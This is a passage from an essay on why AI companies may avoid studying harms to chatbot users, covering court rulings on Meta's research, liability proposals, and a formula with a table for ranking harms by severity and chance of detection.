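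Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and sided with Meta, according to a brief from two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice (*Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States*, 2026). In July an appeals court let Williams's ruling stand because it contained no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). That test is demanding, so the decision doesn't mean the appeals court agreed with her.

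One of the California rulings holds that a lawyer's advice on the direction of a company's future research is confidential, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. If a company follows its lawyers' advice not to study a harm, that advice can therefore stay confidential, because there are no findings to destroy or conceal.

AI companies have a financial incentive not to look for harm, but this doesn't prove that they avoid looking. OpenAI published its estimates of users in crisis two months after Adam Raine's parents sued it, though a cautious lawyer might have advised against it. The strength of the incentive depends on how much harm a company prevents once it has looked. Suppose a company expects 100 lawsuits, and each one it loses costs $5 million. If it never studied the harm, it loses 30% of them, which costs $150 million. If it studied the harm but did nothing,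 it loses 60%, which costs $300 million. Using what it learned to prevent half the cases would reduce that to $150 million. In this example, studying the harm saves the company money only if it then prevents more than half of the cases.

Courts could change this by making ignorance a weaker defence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a "malfunction doctrine", under which a plaintiff could reach a jury with less proof if a model had clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. If the doctrine raised the share of suits the company lost without a study from 30% to 50%, the company would pay $250 million. A study would then save it money if it prevented more than about 17 of the 100 cases.

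Strauss and colleagues suggest legal protection, or "safe harbors", for companies that give outside researchers access to their data. Legislators could extend this protection to a company's own studies, but it should cover only the research itself. A company that found a serious fault and left it unfixed for a year should still be liable for the harm that followed.

An article in Lawfare supports a duty to warn people in danger. Companies could escape that duty by reading fewer conversations, so it would need a matching duty to monitor. Liability could also discourage companies from helping users in crisis. Gringras explains that under American law, someone who had no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help and falling short. If courts applied this rule to chatbots, a company that offered poor crisis support could be worse off than one that offered none. Minimum standards for every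 large developer would remove the advantage of offering none.

### Ranking harms by more than the count

A company can correct for poor detection by dividing the number of cases it has seen by its estimate of the chance of seeing one. It can then multiply the result by a weight for how serious the harm is:

Priority = severity × cases seen / chance of detection

For harm A, 10 cases divided by 1% gives 1,000, and for harm B, 20 divided by 20% gives 100, which puts them in the right order if they are equally serious. The company won't know the chance of detection exactly, so it should use a range. The next table uses ranges for A, B and a third harm, C, which the company has never seen. In the table, a case of B counts as five times as bad as a case of A, and a case of C counts as 20 times as bad as a case of A.

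| Harm | Cases seen | Chance of detection | Estimated cases | Severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5% to 4% | 250 to 2,000 | 1 | 250 to 2,000 |
| B | 20 | 15% to 25% | 80 to 133 | 5 | 400 to 667 |
| C | 0 | 2% | 0 to 150 | 20 | 0 to 3,000 |

A reasonable upper limit for C is 150 cases, because a company that sees 2% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none of them. Dividing zero by 2% would give an estimate of zero, which is far too confident. Chance also widens the ranges for A and B, since a company that expects to see 10 cases could easily see 6 or 14.

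The table doesn't show whether A or B should come first, but it shows what to measure next. More work on detecting B would hardly change the ranking. If a follow-up study of a few hundred users narrowed the estimated chance of detecting A to between 0.8% and 1.2%, the company could estimate 833 to 1,250 cases and put A above B. The company should also look harder for C, which could be the most or least important of the three.

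Dividing the number of detected cases by a small chance of detection magnifies mistakes. If the company has a 0.5% chance of detecting each case of A, one false report adds 200 cases to the estimate, so staff should check reports of poorly detected harms most carefully. They should also update the chance of detection when a harm gets into the news, to help avoid overreacting to the publicity. If publicity raises the chance of detecting B from 20% to 60%, the company will see 60 cases instead of 20, but dividing by the new chance will still give an estimate of 100.

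The severity weights are moral judgements, and people will disagree about how many ruined marriages are as bad as one death. The company should publish its weights and show how the ranking changes under different ones. For example, with the original estimates of 1,000 cases of A and 100 of B, B ranks above A only if one case of B is more than ten times as bad as one case of A.

The ranking also doesn't show where money will do the most good. Suppose a company could spend the same amount to prevent either 80% of B (80 cases) or 5% of A (50 cases). If the two harms were equally serious, it should start with B. It should still set aside part of its budget for finding harms like C, because a team with no cases to report will rarely win funding over a team with 20.
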